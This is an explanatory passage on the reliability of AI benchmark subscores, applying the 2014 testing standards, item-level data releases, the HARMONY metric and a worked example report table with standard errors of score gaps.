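Standard 2.4 covers differences between scores separately because the difference between two subscores can be unreliable even when both subscores are good. According to the comment on Standard 1.14, in the chapter *Validity*, evidence for two separate scores doesn't necessarily justify conclusions about the difference between them. A developer can use Haberman's criterion to show that a subscore is reliable and distinct, but one who wants readers to compare subscores also has to meet Standard 2.4.

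Other rules in the 2014 edition address problems that have since appeared in AI testing. If a test compares pupils within a grade, its publisher should calculate reliability separately for each grade, because combining grades makes the test look more reliable than it is. A leaderboard that mixes 2023 models with current ones has the same problem. Developers also shouldn't substitute one kind of reliability for another. For example, agreement between SkillEval's training runs doesn't show that its skill estimates would repeat on new items.

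The 2014 edition leaves the minimum reliability to professional judgement, but calls for more precision when a decision has serious consequences or is hard to reverse. Sinharay's survey of operational tests showed that exam boards don't always follow the rules on subscores.

Many papers on subscores cite the testing standards by an older numbering. Sinharay and colleagues, for example, cite two standards from the 1999 edition: 1.12, on showing that separate scores are distinct, and 5.12, on not reporting scores for individuals without evidence that they are valid, comparable and reliable. In the 2014 edition, 1.12 is about the mental processes of test takers, and the rule on distinct scores is in 1.14.

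The rules may change again. In June 2024, the three organisations named a 16-member committee to revise the 2014 edition (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). The committee was still presenting proposed changes and inviting comments at AERA and NCME sessions in 2026. The programme for NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a session on 10 April about the "Foundations" chapters, which include those on validity and reliability.

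### What benchmark papers report

Developers of AI benchmarks have no comparable rules to follow, and most of them publish subscores without any measure of uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from six leading conferences, up to 2024, that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts answered the same questions about each paper.

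One question was whether each paper gave scores for any subset of the task, for example by difficulty. The experts recorded 363 yeses and 91 noes. The total is nine more than the number of papers, which the review doesn't explain, but the share of yeses is about 80% either way. Because any breakdown counted, fewer papers may have reported subscores for separate subjects or skills. When two experts independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, they agreed on this question only 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both had answered at random.

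Only 16% of the papers, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even if all 71 also reported subscores, at most about one in five of the papers with subscores gave a measure of uncertainty for any score. The share that gave one for each subscore must be lower, but the review didn't count it. The figures also leave out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference, such as many on current leaderboards.

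Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark developers. It recommends measuring the parts of a composite ability separately, which leads to more subscores, and reporting uncertainty estimates for all "primary scores", which a developer could take to mean only the total. A developer could follow the whole checklist and still publish a profile that is mostly noise, because nothing on it specifically requires reporting the reliability of each subscore, evidence that subscores are distinct, or the standard error of a difference.

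The paper acknowledges that confidence intervals may sometimes cost too much to calculate. That is a fair concern when an interval requires running an expensive AI agent many times. But when items are marked right or wrong, anyone can calculate a basic standard error from the score and the number of items.

### Publishing the answer to every item

Researchers can't calculate reliability or PRMSE from the published scores alone. A leaderboard with a chemistry column and a law column shows how strongly the two scores correlate, but not how much noise each contains. To estimate the noise, researchers need to know which items each AI model got right. They can then, for example, split the chemistry items in half and check how closely the models' scores on the two halves agree.

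*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that benchmark developers and testers should publish AI models' answers to individual items by default. They already produce this data whenever they run a benchmark, but usually discard it after calculating the averages. The researchers built an archive, OpenEval, to show that a common format is practical. Each record contains the item, the exact input the model received, the model's settings, its response and one or more scores. The archive has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 AI models to over 160,000 items.

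The datasets range from 11 to 252 AI models. A dataset with 11 models is nearly useless for estimating correlations between subscores, and even 252 is far below the roughly 1,200 examinees that Wedman and Lyrén needed for dependable results on the Swedish admission test. A shared archive helps because testers can pool their results instead of each analysing a few dozen models.

Item-level data can also show that a group of items measures something other than the skill in its name. One example comes from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tests. Items in one of its tasks give facts such as "wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf", then ask what Emily is afraid of. A factor analysis of this task, followed by a grouping of similar items, produced three clear clusters that matched the correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one cluster, and 326 of the 332 with the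 answer "wolf" were in another. The clusters apparently arose because AI models differed in which animals they tended to name, though someone might have reported them as three reasoning skills. Subscores based on these clusters could easily be reliable and distinct but still reveal little about reasoning.

The same paper found four factors in MMLU-Pro. Items from the same subject, such as physics or psychology, often belonged to different factors, which suggests that the usual subject scores may group the wrong items together. GPT-5 read the 100 items most strongly related to each factor and proposed a label, which the researchers then edited. The labels describe formal multi-step problem solving, recall with simple reasoning, explaining concepts, and judging cases. However, an AI model can find a plausible theme in almost any 100 items. Scores on the four groups correlated with scores on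 two other benchmarks broadly as the researchers expected, but the paper calls the result descriptive, not definitive.

The main objection to publishing item-level data is that the questions may leak into training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. The paper argues that a public list of items helps developers remove them from training data and outsiders investigate suspected leaks. This works only if developers want to remove the items. Its other suggestions are stronger: keeping some items secret, giving access only to approved researchers, or publishing after a fixed delay.

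Outsiders can check subscores without seeing the questions. A table with one row per AI model, one column per item, a subject label for each column and a 1 or 0 in each cell is enough to calculate reliabilities, correlations and both PRMSEs. MLCommons could release such a table for AILuminate and keep its prompts confidential. Approved researchers would still need to see the questions to find wrong answer keys or a problem like the one in bAbI.

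The other objection is the extra work. The responses already exist, so a tester has to convert, check and upload them but doesn't have to run the AI models again. OpenEval provides a program that checks the format and others that convert results from common testing software. Maintaining a shared archive takes more work, and the authors acknowledge that it would require a sustained effort by many groups.

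### HARMONY and uneven scores

Another proposal is to publish a single number that indicates when a total hides uneven performance. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes one called HARMONY, which ranges from 0 to 1. A high value is supposed to mean that the total represents an AI model's performance across the whole benchmark.

The first step is to divide the benchmark into between 2 and 20 subdomains. By default, the method groups items on which the AI model predicts similar answers, so each AI model gets its own subdomains. The next step is to calculate the AI model's accuracy $A_i$ in each of the $k$ subdomains. Then

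$$K_i = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{A_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right], \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i K_i}{\sum_j w_j K_j}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the subdomain's share of the items and $\mu$ is the overall accuracy. $K_i$ is 1 for a subdomain whose accuracy equals the overall accuracy and falls towards 0 as the two move apart. The scale $b$ sets how quickly $K_i$ falls. It is 1.48 times the median distance of the subdomain accuracies from their median, with a minimum of 2 percentage points. HARMONY, $H$, is highest when all the $p_i$ are equal.

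The formula has no term for sampling noise, so it doesn't separate real unevenness from chance. Because $b$ grows with the spread of the accuracies, HARMONY also often doesn't distinguish a small spread from a large one. The table applies HARMONY to three invented AI models on benchmarks with five equal-sized subdomains.

| Accuracy in the five subdomains | Items in each | Standard error of each accuracy | HARMONY |
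|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 65%, 70%, 75%, 80% | 20 | About 10 points | 0.87 |
| 60%, 65%, 70%, 75%, 80% | 2,000 | About 1 point | 0.87 |
| 40%, 55%, 70%, 85%, 100% | 2,000 | About 1 point or less | 0.87 |

With 20 items per subdomain, an AI model that is equally good at everything would usually show a spread at least as wide as the one in the first row, just by chance. The same spread almost entirely reflects real differences in ability when each subdomain has 2,000 items. The third AI model's profile is three times as uneven, and its HARMONY is also 0.87.

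A low HARMONY value can come from an uneven split of items, even when performance is even. If one subdomain has 90% of the items and another has 10%, an AI model with the same accuracy in both has a HARMONY of 0.47. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend the measure to reflect both the balance of items and the AI model's strengths, but a reader who sees only the number can't tell which one made it low.

To account for the noise, a tester could simulate results for an AI model with the same true accuracy in every subdomain and see what values of HARMONY come out. With 2,000 items in each of five subdomains, such a model would usually score above 0.95, so a score of 0.87 would be evidence of real differences between subdomains. With 20 items in each, it would often score 0.87 or lower.

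Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied HARMONY to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 AI models. They also removed items that were very similar to others and recalculated the totals. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but often changed significantly on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. They see this as evidence that totals are less trustworthy on benchmarks with low HARMONY. However, they removed more items from those benchmarks, which may account for part of the larger change. The PubMedQA result still shows that a total can depend on the mixture of items. HARMONY may help testers decide which benchmarks to examine, but readers also need the subscores and their standard errors.

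### A report table for one benchmark

A table that met the 2014 rules could be short. The one below is for an invented benchmark with 750 items in four subjects and a pool of 300 recent AI models. Because the subjects differ in difficulty, each subscore is scaled to have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 across the pool. The total is the average of the four subscores. The true scores in mathematics, coding and chemistry correlate with one another at 0.90, and the true score in law correlates with each of them at 0.70.

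| Subject | Items | One AI model's score | Reliability (the subscore's PRMSE) | Standard error | Total's PRMSE | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 400 | 62 | 0.94 | 2.4 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Coding | 200 | 59 | 0.89 | 3.3 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Law | 100 | 51 | 0.81 | 4.4 | 0.66 | Yes |
| Chemistry | 50 | 51 | 0.68 | 5.7 | 0.85 | No |

The standard error of a subscore is the pool's standard deviation multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$, where $r$ is the reliability. For law, this is $10\sqrt{1-0.81}$, or 4.4.

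The law subscore has half as many items as the coding subscore but more added value, because the total predicts law ability poorly. Chemistry is so closely related to mathematics and coding that it would need about 160 items, instead of 50, before its subscore predicted true chemistry ability better than the total does.

The AI model scored 11 points lower in both law and chemistry than in mathematics. To see whether either gap is larger than chance would explain, a reader needs the standard error of a difference:

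$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$$

For mathematics and law, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{2.4^2 + 4.4^2}$, or 5.0 points. An AI model with no true difference between the two would show a gap of more than 9.8 points (1.96 standard errors) only 5% of the time. The last column of the next table gives Brennan's index, the share of the variation in such gaps across the pool that comes from true differences.

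| Comparison | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed at the 5% level | Clears it? | Share of variation that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and law | 11 | 5.0 | 9.8 | Yes | 0.68 |
| Mathematics and chemistry | 11 | 6.2 | 12.1 | No | 0.32 |

The two gaps are the same size, but only the gap with law is too large to be explained by noise. The AI model may well be weaker in chemistry than in mathematics, relative to the pool, but 50 chemistry items are too few to show it.

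The 9.8-point threshold applies to a reader who decided before seeing the scores to compare mathematics with law. Four subscores form six pairs, and someone who looks through all six for a large gap is more likely to find one by chance. To correct for this, dividing the 5% error rate by six raises the threshold for mathematics and law to 13.2 points, so the 11-point gap falls below it.

The formula also assumes that the errors in the two subscores are independent. That is reasonable when the subscores have no items in common and a program marks the answers. If some items count towards both subscores, or one AI judge misreads the model's style in both subjects, the errors are related and the formula gives the wrong figure.

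The notes under such a table should list the AI models in the pool and their release dates, the method used to estimate reliability, and any judge and its instructions. The coding result is narrow (0.89 against 0.85), so with a pool of 300 models it also needs a confidence interval before anyone treats it as a clear pass.

A developer with benchmark results for only a dozen AI models can't fill in the reliability and PRMSE columns with any confidence. The developer can still publish the number of items and a standard error for each percentage score, which requires results from only one AI model. For an AI model that gets 70% of the 50 chemistry items right, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points.
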